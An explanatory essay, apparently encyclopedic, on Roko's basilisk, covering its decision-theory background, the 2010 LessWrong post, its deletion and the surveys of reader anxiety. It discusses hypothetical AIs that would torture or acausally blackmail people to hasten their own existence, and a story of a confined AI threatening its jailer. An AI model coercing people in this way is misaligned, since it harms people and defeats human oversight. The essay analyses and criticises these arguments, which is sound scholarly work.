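# Roko's basilisk and related arguments: would a future superintelligence punish those who did not help it?

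## Three arguments under one name, and the decision theory they use

Roko's basilisk is the argument that a benevolent future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, would have reason to harm people who knew it was possible and did not help create it. A user called Roko posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. In legend a basilisk kills with a glance, and the name stuck because merely learning of Roko's argument would endanger people if it were sound. LessWrong's own article on the affair reports that users there broadly rejected it. It became famous anyway, and people now use the name for several different arguments.

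All three arguments conclude that people should help create a superintelligence or risk being punished by it. They concern a punishing AI, a hypothetical superintelligence that harms people who knew of it and did not help create it. Their premises differ considerably, but popular accounts tend to blur them. The Conversation, for instance, compares a person who has heard of the basilisk to the player in a puzzle about a supercomputer that predicts choices, brings in simulation theories, and arrives at Pascal's wager, all in a few sentences. An objection that defeats one of these arguments may not defeat another, so it is useful to separate them.

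### Three routes to the conclusion

One argument is a wager. A punishing AI might exist one day, whether because its builders were cruel or because they blundered, and the argument doesn't depend on its motives. The probability may be tiny, but the punishment could be so terrible that even a small chance of it outweighs the modest burden of helping. Blaise Pascal argued for belief in God along similar lines in the seventeenth century, and *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, a paper that treats such thought experiments as a kind of implicit religion, examines how the basilisk draws on earlier religious arguments.

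In his own argument, Roko supposed that a highly moral AI would want to exist as soon as possible, and that people who foresaw punishment would work harder to build it. The AI would then have a reason to adopt a policy of punishing those who did not help, even though it can send nothing back in time to the people it wants to influence. This is an acausal threat, which works only because its target predicts the threatener's policy, without any message or other causal contact from the threatener.

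The remaining argument relies on simulation. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a forum post, sets aside blackmail and acausal deals and starts from the computational theory of mind, on which thinking is a kind of computation that a computer could in principle carry out. If that theory is right, a person's present experiences could be part of a simulation run by someone else. The post then describes an observer who wonders whether to help create simulated observers who wonder the same thing and suffer horribly if they answer no. Anyone who considers the question might be one of those simulated observers. The worry concerns self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when one is, because the person might be either the original or a copy already in the AI's power.

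### Where the acausal premise does its work

Suppose a woman believes that a punishing AI will exist, read the surviving records of who helped, and act on them. Like a taxpayer who expects an audit, she acts first, and her refusal would be one cause of a later punishment. Suppose also that helping would take 100 units of whatever she values and spare her completely, while the punishment would take 1,000,000. If she thinks refusing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of punishment, she would lose 1,000 units on average by refusing and 100 by helping, so she should help. If she puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, she would lose only 10 units on average by refusing, so she should refuse. The two options are equal at 1 in 10,000. Any of these numbers can be doubted, but the calculation doesn't require the future to affect the past.

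The odd part is the AI's decision to punish. By the time the AI exists, the woman has either helped or not. Punishing her uses up resources and cannot make the AI exist any sooner. An AI that weighs only the effects of its acts therefore has no reason to punish her, unless somebody is still around to deter or the AI values cruelty for its own sake. If the woman can work this out in advance, she has to lower her estimate of 1 in 1,000.

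The acausal premise serves only to explain why an AI would still punish people once the past is fixed. It is unnecessary if the AI is malicious or its programmers hard-wire the punishment. But Roko was writing about an AI that uses its resources to bring about good outcomes, and his argument needs the premise.

LessWrong's article illustrates this with Alice, who lives earlier, and Bob, who lives later. Bob is a program that does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows his exact source code, so she can predict this before he is built. If she is certain that he will exist one day, his policy seems to force her to pay. But if Bob instead counts only the causal effects of his actions, he will not waste resources on rewarding or punishing a one-off decision that lies in the past. Alice can see this from his code, so the threat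 fails. Only Bob's way of deciding differs between the two cases. In both, Alice needs no unusual decision theory, because she only has to predict Bob correctly and act in her own interest.

Much the same holds for the simulation argument. If the woman is a copy inside the AI's computer, her refusal comes before her punishment there and helps bring it about. Her difficulty is that she cannot tell where she is. (Someone who presses this argument still owes an account of why an AI would spend computing power on such copies, and one possible account is an acausal threat.)

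### Credence and expected utility

The calculation about helping and refusing used two concepts from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. A person's credence in a claim is the probability she assigns to it, which she revises by Bayes' rule when she gets new evidence. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Decision theorists of most schools advise choosing the act with the highest expected utility.

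When choosing between acts, we have to consider how each act changes the probability of the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he passes or fails, so he should not study. He has forgotten that studying raises his chance of passing.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for such a case. Passing is worth 1 to the student if she studied and 5 if she had fun instead; failing is worth −8 if she studied and −2 if she did not. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should therefore study, even though she would rather have had fun whether she passes or fails. The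 probabilities have to vary with the act, but decision theorists dispute which kind of link between act and outcome should make them vary.

### Correlation without causation

Suppose that storms come on 20 days in 100, and that a barometer's needle drops before 18 of those storms and on 8 of the 80 calm days. The needle drops on 26 days in all, and a storm follows on 18 of them, so by Bayes' rule someone who sees it drop should raise her credence in a storm from 20% to about 69%. Falling air pressure causes both the drop and the storm, and the needle itself has no effect on the weather. If she pushes the needle down with her finger, the chance of a storm stays at 20%.

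The link between needle and storm is a noncausal dependence, meaning that learning one fact changes the probability of the other, though neither causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next one will too, because it suggests that the coin favours heads, but the first toss has no effect on the second.

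Nobody tries to prevent a storm by holding up a barometer's needle. If a person moves the needle herself, its position is no longer evidence about the air pressure. The hard cases are those in which her choice is itself evidence about something she cannot affect. Someone who thinks she should count that evidence when deciding believes in acausal influence, meaning that she treats a noncausal dependence between her choice and something else as a reason for choosing.

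### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case in 1960. Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay and returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). A woman has two boxes in front of her. The clear one holds $1,000, and the closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice and gone away. It put the million in the closed box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. The woman knows all of this, including that the predictor gets such forecasts right 99% of the time.

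| | The closed box is full | The closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. News that she took only the closed box would be excellent, since it would make it 99% likely that the box held a million. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, work the case through. Treating dollars as units of value, a follower of EDT compares

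- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and leaves the clear box where it is. (In one passage the paper prints $999,000 for the single box. That is a slip, and the same probabilities give $990,000 a little further on.)

According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The predictor has left, and nothing the woman does now can change what is in the closed box. If p is her credence that the box is full, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000 in expectation, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about which of the two theories is correct here.

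The two calculations have the same form. Write Cr for credence, U for utility, a for an act and s for a possible state of the world, such as "the closed box is full". Then

EDT: expected utility of a = Σ Cr(s | a) × U(a and s)

CDT: expected utility of a = Σ Cr(s | do(a)) × U(a and s)

where Σ means adding up over all the possible states. Cr(s | a) is the credence in s on learning that a happens. Cr(s | do(a)) is the credence in s when one reaches in and sets the act to a, letting the change spread only to what the act causes. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, and the barometer shows the difference: the credence in a storm given that the needle drops is 69%, and the credence given that somebody makes it drop is 20%. In Newcomb's problem the contents of the box lie outside the act's causal reach, so Cr(full | do(a)) is simply p for both acts. There are other ways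 to write CDT down. David Lewis, for one, summed over hypotheses about how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the different versions give the same advice wherever their background assumptions hold.

Most of the time EDT and CDT agree too. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two theories' formulas give equal values whenever the act causes every correlation between it and anything else. This is true for the woman who fears that an AI will read the records, if her refusal is correlated with her punishment only because it leaves a record that the AI later reads. Both theories then give her the same answer, so an argument about Newcomb's problem won't help her decide.

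If the predictor is right with probability q, a follower of EDT values the closed box alone at $1,000,000 × q and both boxes at $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q. These values are equal at q = 0.5005, so the theories recommend different choices when the predictor is more accurate than that.

| Predictor's accuracy | EDT's value for one box | EDT's value for two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
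| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived this threshold in a more general form. He averages the chooser's credence that the forecast is right given that she takes the thousand and her credence that it is right given that she leaves it, because the two may differ. EDT and CDT conflict once this average exceeds (1 + r) / 2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one, here 0.001. At that ratio, a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to produce the conflict, so the absence of perfect predictors is not a reason to dismiss the puzzle.

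### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The same conflict arises in the prisoner's dilemma, which avoids the seemingly contrived predictor who scans minds and fills boxes. In this standard example from game theory, two players who cannot communicate must each cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a version in which the players are identical deterministic agents and each knows that the other is identical. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the copy's.

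| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| The agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A follower of CDT treats the copy's move as fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so defecting is worth 1 more whatever p is. The copy reasons identically, so both defect and each gets 1. A follower of EDT notes that the two moves are sure to match, so she would expect a payoff of 2 on learning that she had cooperated and 1 on learning that she had defected. She and the copy therefore both cooperate, and each gets 2.

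The match need not be perfect. If the copy makes the same move 90% of the time, a follower of EDT expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. The break-even point is 75%, much higher than in Newcomb's problem, because the gain from defecting (1) is now half the gain from the other player's cooperation (2). Lewis's formula with r = 0.5 gives the same 75%.

The other player need not be a copy. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, two prisoners each face five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Under EDT, a prisoner who is 80% confident that her partner will decide as she does can expect 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 if she stays silent. EDT therefore favours silence, while CDT favours confessing because it shortens her sentence whatever her partner has done.

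Lewis argued that the two puzzles are really one. Let each prisoner have $1,000 within reach, to take or leave, and let each receive $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves his thousand. That is a prisoner's dilemma. For either prisoner it is also Newcomb's problem, since the best way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of him in a replica of his situation and watch, and a like-minded fellow prisoner is such a replica, if a rough one. The prediction does not have to come first. It could come at the same moment as the choice, or even later, so long as the choice has no effect on it. (Lewis himself would take the thousand in both cases, however reliable the replica.)

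Roko's argument uses this equivalence to get from two prisoners to a threat across time. According to LessWrong's article, Alice has a copy of Bob's source code in her head insofar as she models him accurately. Their decisions would then be linked, like those of two copies in a prisoner's dilemma, even though Bob does not exist yet. In terms of Newcomb's problem, Bob, the AI, chooses between the boxes, and Alice, the human, is the predictor. Her help corresponds to the million dollars, and she has either provided it or not by the time Bob acts. Punishing people who refused to help corresponds to giving up the $1,000.

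The comparison is imperfect, however, because Newcomb's chooser cannot see into the closed box, while an AI with the records can see whether someone helped. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a variant in which both boxes are transparent and the chooser can see the million. In that case, a follower of EDT takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT does, because her choice gives her no new evidence about what the boxes contain. An AI that has read that a certain person refused to help is in the same position. Punishing her would not be evidence that she had helped, so EDT gives the AI no more reason to punish than CDT does, even though EDT allows for noncausal dependence. For the threat to work, the AI must decide as if it were settling its policy before looking at the records. Roko took this way of deciding from timeless decision theory, a forerunner of updateless and functional decision theory.

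## What Roko argued in 2010, and what became of it

Roko published his argument on 23 July 2010, in a post called "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He was a prolific contributor to LessWrong and an intern at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a charity, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that worked on making superintelligence safe. The day before, he had written about people who want to give such causes everything they have, and about the guilt and threatened break-ups that follow. In the new post, he described the fear of punishment as a further burden on the same donors. The post is no longer on the site, but *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a wiki critical of LessWrong, reproduces its central passage and reconstructs the rest.

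Some of Roko's ideas were already in circulation. In February 2010 Stuart Armstrong posted a story on LessWrong in which a confined AI threatens to torture simulated copies of its jailer, who might himself be one of the copies. In March he described "acausal blackmail" as a consequence of timeless decision theory. A man who had shared lodgings with Roko in Oxford while visiting the university's Future of Humanity Institute later wrote that Roko's post drew on garbled versions of his work there, and that he had been discussing some unsolved parts of it with Roko. He didn't describe the original work, so it is hard to tell what Roko changed.

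### The argument step by step

Roko wrote for readers who knew the site's jargon, and he left several steps unstated. With the gaps filled in, the argument is roughly this:

1. A benevolent superintelligence would prevent so much suffering and death that it would do more good the sooner it existed.
2. Donations to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some comparable ruin, make it more likely that such an AI will arrive.
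3. The AI could adopt a policy of punishing people who knew about existential risk and gave less than they could.
4. Some people alive today can foresee this policy by thinking about the AI, and fear of it would make them give more.
5. An AI that cares only about the total good would accept the suffering of the people it punishes as the price of arriving sooner.
6. It would therefore punish those who knew of the risks and did not give all of their disposable income.

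A threat cannot influence someone who has never thought about it, so under this policy the AI would spare people who don't know about it. On Roko's account, the AI might torture a woman who gives 30% of her spare income to reducing existential risk, but leave her neighbour, who has never heard of the subject and gives nothing, to enjoy a world of "fun and plenty". Roko also thought that people who had considered the argument would be in the most danger, because they would be better at modelling the AI. Giving more out of fear might not save them, since it would show that threats worked on them.

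Roko was vague about how much people had to give to escape punishment. In one sentence the AI punishes everyone who gave less than 100%, and a little later it punishes, "say, the least generous half" of donors. A donor can meet the first standard by giving everything, but the second makes donors compete with one another, because somebody will be in the bottom half however much they all give.

The title refers to Roko's proposed way to avoid punishment. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Roko reasoned that a woman who buys a lottery ticket will win in some branch, and that if she has firmly committed to donating the winnings, she has kept her side of the bargain with the AI. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure". The solution is odd because lotteries pay out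 less than they take in, so an AI that accepted tickets would get less from her on average than if she had donated the price of one.

Roko presented this as an "ominous possibility" and did not claim that it was likely. In the post he asked readers to suppose a probability of 1%, and months later he wrote about "1/500 type numbers".

### What the post was attacking

The benevolent AI in the argument came from a 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who went on to found LessWrong. He suggested that programmers build a superintelligence instead of trying to write down human values themselves. It would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder, and act where those wishes agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. The wishes are extrapolated because they are those of better-informed versions of the same people, and coherent to the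 extent that they agree. For example, a patient who asks for a drug without knowing that she is allergic to it would, after extrapolation, want a different drug.

CEV is appealing because it leaves room for moral progress. If programmers in 1800 had written their own values into an all-powerful machine, they would have preserved the errors of their century, and programmers today have no reason to think they are free of such errors. But CEV only described a goal, and nobody has turned it into a working algorithm. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky has described it as "obsolete as of 2004", though people still discussed it in 2010 as a plan for a safe AI.

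Roko complained that an AI with this goal might torture the people who had paid for it. In the comments on his post, a user called Gerard objected that threats of torture were unlikely to bring in donations and more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to SIAI's gates. Roko agreed, replying that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted SIAI to replace CEV with a goal that could not use threats against people who were trying to reduce existential risk. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a correction posted on LessWrong, quotes this exchange to show that Roko was arguing against building such an AI.

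### Could an AI that tortures people be benevolent?

The fifth step is the moral premise, and Roko's defence of it was brief. He admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. About 150,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently powerful AI might save most of them. Suppose that the threat brings its arrival forward by one day, and that it must then torture 500 people to carry out its policy. If it saves everyone who would have died on that day, it prevents 300 deaths for each person it tortures. A utilitarian who thinks that one such torture is worse than 300 deaths would still refuse. If the threat gains a year, the ratio is about 110,000 to 1, and refusing becomes much harder to defend on utilitarian grounds. (The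 sum also assumes that torturing people later is needed to produce the gain, which is where most critics attack the argument.)

Roko had some reason to expect his audience to accept such trades. Yudkowsky had argued on LessWrong that we should let one person be tortured for fifty years if this kept dust specks out of enough people's eyes. A critic commenting on Bensinger's post cited this way of counting harms in Roko's favour.

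Yudkowsky denied that the conclusion followed. LessWrong's article reports his view that an AI that tortured and blackmailed people would be neither friendly nor utilitarian, because torture and threats are contrary to common human values. Elsewhere he gave a probability of "~0" that a friendly AI would torture people who had not helped it exist. He added that if he had expected any design to do this, he would have built a different AI.

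So the two men agreed that nobody should build an AI that behaves like this. They disagreed about whether CEV describes such an AI, and Roko's case that it does is weak. Under CEV, the AI would act on what improved versions of people would want, so it would maximise total well-being only if they would want that. Roko needed them to be utilitarian enough to approve of torturing donors, and he seems to have assumed this without arguing for it. A commenter under Bensinger's post reduced the argument to its moral claims: utilitarians will commit atrocities for the greater good, CEV is utilitarian, and so CEV is dangerous. This version doesn't use decision theory and depends entirely on whether CEV is utilitarian in the relevant sense.

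Yudkowsky's near-zero probability is hard to verify too, because nobody can run the extrapolation and people have sincerely approved of very cruel punishments in the past. But most legal systems that punish people as a deterrent try to match the penalty to the offence. Roko's AI would torture someone for giving away only part of her income, and reward her neighbour for never having heard of the problem. Better-informed people would probably reject that as grossly unfair, in which case an AI acting on their wishes would not do it. Roko's AI is benevolent only by the standards of someone who cares about total welfare and puts no limit on what the AI may do to individuals to increase it.

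### How a warning became an appeal for money

Popular versions of the basilisk usually end with advice to help the AI or fund its builders. Bensinger attributes this to a logical error. Roko claimed that if people build this kind of AI, it will torture those who do not help. Someone who accepts that claim could conclude that they should help, or, as Roko did, that people should not build the AI.

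RationalWiki once introduced the basilisk as an argument that people used to win converts and even donations. Bensinger objected that nobody had ever cited an example of this. Other outlets then repeated the claim. Business Insider, for instance, said the moral of the story was to help the robots. The mistake matters because writing a bad philosophical argument on somebody else's blog is a much smaller offence than using one to extort money.

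The correction is right about Roko's conclusion, but it makes the post sound more straightforward than it was. Roko wrote for donors, mentioned giving more as a possible response to the threat, and named the post after a scheme for satisfying the AI cheaply. He made his call to replace CEV in the comments. A hurried reader could conclude that Roko wanted people to donate more, even though he warned that donating out of fear might make matters worse.

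A 2016 survey of people connected with LessWrong provides some evidence on whether MIRI, SIAI's successor, profited from the basilisk. The roughly 5% of respondents who called Roko's argument correct were about twice as likely as the others to have donated to MIRI. But together they had given about $6,600, roughly 5% of the total reported, which is in line with their share of respondents. The amounts are self-reported, and a single false answer could distort them. People who worry about AI are also more likely both to donate and to have thought about the basilisk. The survey therefore gives little support to the suspicion that the basilisk brought in money, but it cannot rule it out.

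### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied under the post, partly in capital letters, and called Roko an idiot. He told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive for blackmail. He also wrote that people should ignore such threats, and doubted that anyone foolish enough to dwell on them knew enough to be in danger. Within four hours the post and the whole discussion were gone. In the notice that replaced them, Yudkowsky wrote that the post had done "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this would justify removing it even if everything else in it was false, "which is hopefully the case".

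Roko deleted the rest of his posts and comments and left the site. He came back briefly a few months later to say he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

The ban lasted until October 2015, a little over five years. Moderators removed comments on the subject, and users resorted to hints. One user protested by threatening to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely each time a moderator censored a post. He planned to email right-wing bloggers, hoping to provoke harmful regulation, but Yudkowsky did not give in. About halfway through the ban, however, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit and joined the discussion.

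Because of this silence, RationalWiki became the main source on the affair for several years. In July 2014 David Auerbach wrote about it for Slate under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and claimed that at least some LessWrong members believed everything the argument requires. Bensinger replied that Auerbach had not shown how many, if any, did. The ban was the main evidence that anyone on the site took the idea seriously.

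Yudkowsky explained his reaction on Reddit in 2014, in passages that LessWrong's article reproduces. He wrote that he had yelled out of shock that Roko had promptly posted on the public internet an idea that Roko himself believed would lead future AIs to torture people for thinking it. Yudkowsky worried that some unknown variant of the argument might work, though it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about CEV. He called his outburst foolish, and elsewhere described removing the post as "a huge mistake".

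Some sceptics commenting on Bensinger's post doubted this account, and one suggested that Yudkowsky was lying about what he had believed in 2010. His original words only partly support them. He wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more of a motive to do extremely evil things, and he called the post "hopefully" wrong, which he probably would not have done if he had been certain that the argument failed. But he also wrote at the time that he doubted the danger was real for the people reading it. Most likely, he thought this particular threat would probably fail, was less sure about others like it, and was very angry. His later statement that Roko's scenario was "obviously wrong" is more confident than what he wrote in 2010.

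### Information hazards

An information hazard is a risk that comes from people learning something. Usually the danger is that somebody will use the knowledge, as with instructions for making a weapon. Sometimes the knowledge itself harms the person who learns it, as when a description of violence brings back a trauma. The name "basilisk" refers to this second kind. In David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", vandals spray a mind-destroying image on walls. A commenter noticed the resemblance to Roko's idea, and another user coined the phrase "Roko's basilisk" early in 2011.

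Yudkowsky defended deleting the post by arguing that nobody could gain anything from reading it. Suppressing the idea makes sense if the probability that some version of the threat works, multiplied by the harm to a reader if it does, is greater than the benefit of reading about it. If the benefit is zero, any probability above zero is enough, which is why Yudkowsky could say that the argument's plausibility did not matter.

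B was probably not zero, however. Roko had pointed to a possible flaw in a proposed AI design, and LessWrong was then the main public forum for discussing such flaws. Readers who were already frightened could also benefit from hearing the objections. RationalWiki reports that the deleted discussions were mostly counterarguments, and that its editors began to receive emails from distressed LessWrong readers who could not find those counterarguments on LessWrong.

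The calculation also leaves out the effect of the ban on the number of readers. Suppose N people would have come across the idea without a ban and M with one. The expected harm is p × H × N in the first case and p × H × M in the second. If M is larger than N, the ban made things worse whatever p was, and did more damage the more dangerous the idea was. This is almost certainly what happened, because forbidding the subject made it far more interesting to outsiders, which is known as the Streisand effect. Even Roko's former roommate, who thought the information did most readers more harm than good, concluded that deleting the post had been a mistake because more people ended up reading it.

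It is unclear whether Yudkowsky could have foreseen this. Deleting the post quietly or messaging Roko privately might have worked, but his shouting and the disappearance of a whole discussion drew attention. A commenter under Bensinger's post warned against drawing a general lesson, because people rarely hear about attempts at suppression that succeed. LessWrong's article also calls the affair an isolated and unusual case, and quotes a typology of information hazards that often recommends proceeding "as though no such hazard existed". Deleting the post seems a defensible reaction to an uncertain risk, but keeping the ban for five years, after the idea had plainly spread, is much harder to defend.

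Roko's decision to publish the argument was puzzling, because he believed that knowing it might put readers in danger, and the forum was full of people unusually likely to understand it. A commenter defended him on the grounds that someone else would have thought of it anyway and that an early warning left more time to change the AI's design. That defence is reasonable if the warning could have influenced the people designing AI.

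### Who believed it, and who was afraid

The earliest report of distress came from Roko, who wrote that one person at SIAI, who wished to remain anonymous, had worried about the scenario "to the point of having terrible nightmares". In his deletion notice, Yudkowsky referred to harm to "some readers" without saying how many, and RationalWiki gives no count of the emails it received. The writer Gwern Branwen, a LessWrong regular, reported that only a few users seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders were so confident about who was affected when they knew no such people.

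Some people did endorse the argument. In 2013 Michael Anissimov, who had left his job as the institute's advocacy director, told fellow members of a far-right movement that people were "being foolish" not to take the basilisk seriously.

Individual reports like these show that the fear was real for some people. They can't show how common it was. The survey of 2016 at least asked everyone the same questions, and RationalWiki quotes its result on anxiety while warning that the respondents had selected themselves. The survey also asked about belief and about how long people had worried:

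| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | Yes 5.1%; yes, but its conclusions do not apply for other reasons 23.1%; no 71.8% |
| Have you ever felt any anxiety about it? | Yes 8.8%; yes, but only because I worry about everything 11.8%; no 79.4% |
| Are you worrying about it now? | Yes 1.8%; yes, but only because I worry about everything 3.7%; no 94.5% |

About 1,500 to 1,600 people answered each question. Of the 75 who called the argument correct without qualification, eight had said earlier that they did not know what it was. Most of the answers did not suggest lasting distress. When asked for the longest time they had spent worrying, 804 people gave a length of time, and 711 of them (88%) chose an hour or less. The survey's write-up gives 93.8%, but that figure includes people who had never worried. Thirteen people chose a month or longer. The answers also depend heavily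 on the wording, since 53% of respondents gave a length of time here, but only about 21% said that they had ever felt anxious.

None of this gives a rate for people who come across the basilisk elsewhere. A survey of LessWrong's circle reached people unusually interested in AI and decision theory, and it could have missed anyone who had left because the subject upset them.

People continued to worry about the basilisk after the ban ended. Raymond Arnold, one of LessWrong's moderators, has written that about once a month a new user turns up who is frightened of the basilisk or of acausal threats in general. He has found that explaining the flaws in the argument seldom helps, because the frightened person soon finds an exception that the explanation did not cover. He suspects that such people are in a loop of anxiety that more thinking strengthens, so he advises them to sleep, exercise, see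 friends and find something else to think about, and to consult a therapist if the worry persists. One reader replied that he had been thinking about the subject for about ten months and was still afraid that he had thought about it in too much detail. Arnold says that his suggestions are first guesses and that he has not seen anyone go from being badly worried to being calm. He also says that he knows about a hundred people who take the theory of acausal trade seriously and are quite calm about it.

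The most extreme case reported in the press is that of Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a small group known as the Zizians. In 2025 The New York Times reported that she had been preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted her as writing that she had come to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. This is nearly the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punishes people for doing too little to save the world. Her words are evidence that such ideas can preoccupy a person, but not that she accepted Roko's argument.

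### Religion and the press

Many readers have found the argument familiar from religion. RationalWiki suggests that its article will make more sense if readers replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". The anthropologist Beth Singler examines the resemblance more seriously in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. She considers the anxious reactions on the forum as well as the argument, and suggests that people who expect the Singularity to be a being with its own aims are showing implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form without belonging to a recognised faith.

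Her reading helps explain why the basilisk spread so easily outside the circle that invented it. Few people know what timeless decision theory is, but many have heard of a judge who punishes those who knew the truth and held back. This resemblance to religion is little evidence for or against the argument, since an argument can resemble a sermon and still have true premises. Bensinger thought the resemblance had done some damage, because it tempted people to treat Roko's argument as the most similar religious idea and ignore his actual conclusion.

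In 2018 Elon Musk looked up a pun on "Rococo" and "Roko's basilisk" and found that the musician Grimes had used it in a 2015 video. The two became a couple, and journalists explained the basilisk to a much larger audience. An article in The Conversation, for example, wrote of a "vengeful Almighty".

More recently, critics have used the basilisk against the AI industry and against people who warn about AI. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post, brings it up to discredit Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares to oppose building superintelligence. The post says this "unhinged" belief comes from Yudkowsky's website. It did appear there, but Roko wrote it, and Yudkowsky rejected it and took it down.

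In September 2026 Albert Burneko made a more interesting use of the basilisk in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* Engineers at the AI company Anthropic had written publicly that AI might kill everyone within a decade, and Burneko asked why people with such fears mostly went on building it. He described the basilisk as a thought experiment in which people are urged to help bring the AI into existence, and saw the same trick in both cases: somebody imagines a future, treats it as settled, and asks everyone else to adapt to it. He argued that neither allows for people deciding together not to build the AI at all. This is a good reply to the popular version of the basilisk. Roko had drawn much the same conclusion in 2010, at least about the AI that SIAI had in mind.

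## A small chance of a terrible punishment

The wager is the simplest of the three arguments, and it can persuade people who know nothing about timeless decision theory. Someone who fears a punishing AI has to decide whether lowering their risk is worth what they would give up to help. The AI's motive matters to this decision only because it affects how likely they should think the punishment is.

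### When helping pays

Let c be the cost of helping and D the harm the punishment would do her, both in units of whatever she values, and let P stand for her credence. If she refuses, she can expect to lose D × P(punished | not helping). If she helps, she can expect to lose c + D × P(punished | helping), because helping may not save her. So helping pays only if

c < D × [P(punished | not helping) − P(punished | helping)]

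The bracket contains a difference between two probabilities, not the chance that a punishing AI exists. Suppose she is 50% confident that a cruel AI will torture everybody, helpers included. This gives her no reason to help, because she runs the same risk either way. A one-in-a-billion chance of an AI that tortures only non-helpers gives her more reason to help.

Now suppose helping means a loss of 10,000 units and the punishment is a loss of a trillion (10¹²). She thinks there is a one in a million chance, about the same as tossing twenty heads in a row, that an AI will punish non-helpers and spare helpers. She then expects to lose 1,000,000 units if she refuses and 10,000 if she helps, so she should help. But then she thinks of an AI that punishes people who *did* help, perhaps because a rival group built it. If she finds this AI equally likely and equally harsh, the two threats cancel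 out and she would lose 10,000 units by helping without reducing her expected punishment. If she finds it equally harsh but 1% less likely, the two probabilities differ by one in 100 million, and helping reduces her expected punishment by 10,000 units, exactly as much as she loses by helping.

| What she believes | Difference in her risk | Expected harm that helping prevents | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
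| An AI that punishes only non-helpers has a probability of 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | Help |
| An AI that punishes only helpers is equally likely | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| An AI that punishes only helpers is 1% less likely | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 | Either |
| An AI that punishes only helpers is 1% more likely | −1 in 100 million | −10,000 | Refuse |
| An AI that tortures everybody has a probability of 50% | 0 | 0 | Refuse |

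So her decision depends on a 1% difference between two probabilities of about one in a million, and no one can estimate that difference for machines that nobody has built. Severity matters as much as likelihood, so an AI that punishes helpers ten times as harshly removes the reason to help even if it is ten times less likely.

### Pascal and the many gods

Pascal's version of the wager appeared in the *Pensées*, published after his death. If God exists, a believer gains eternal happiness, which Pascal treated as infinitely valuable. If God does not exist, she has given up some worldly pleasures. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so believing has the higher expected utility for anyone who thinks there is any chance that God exists.

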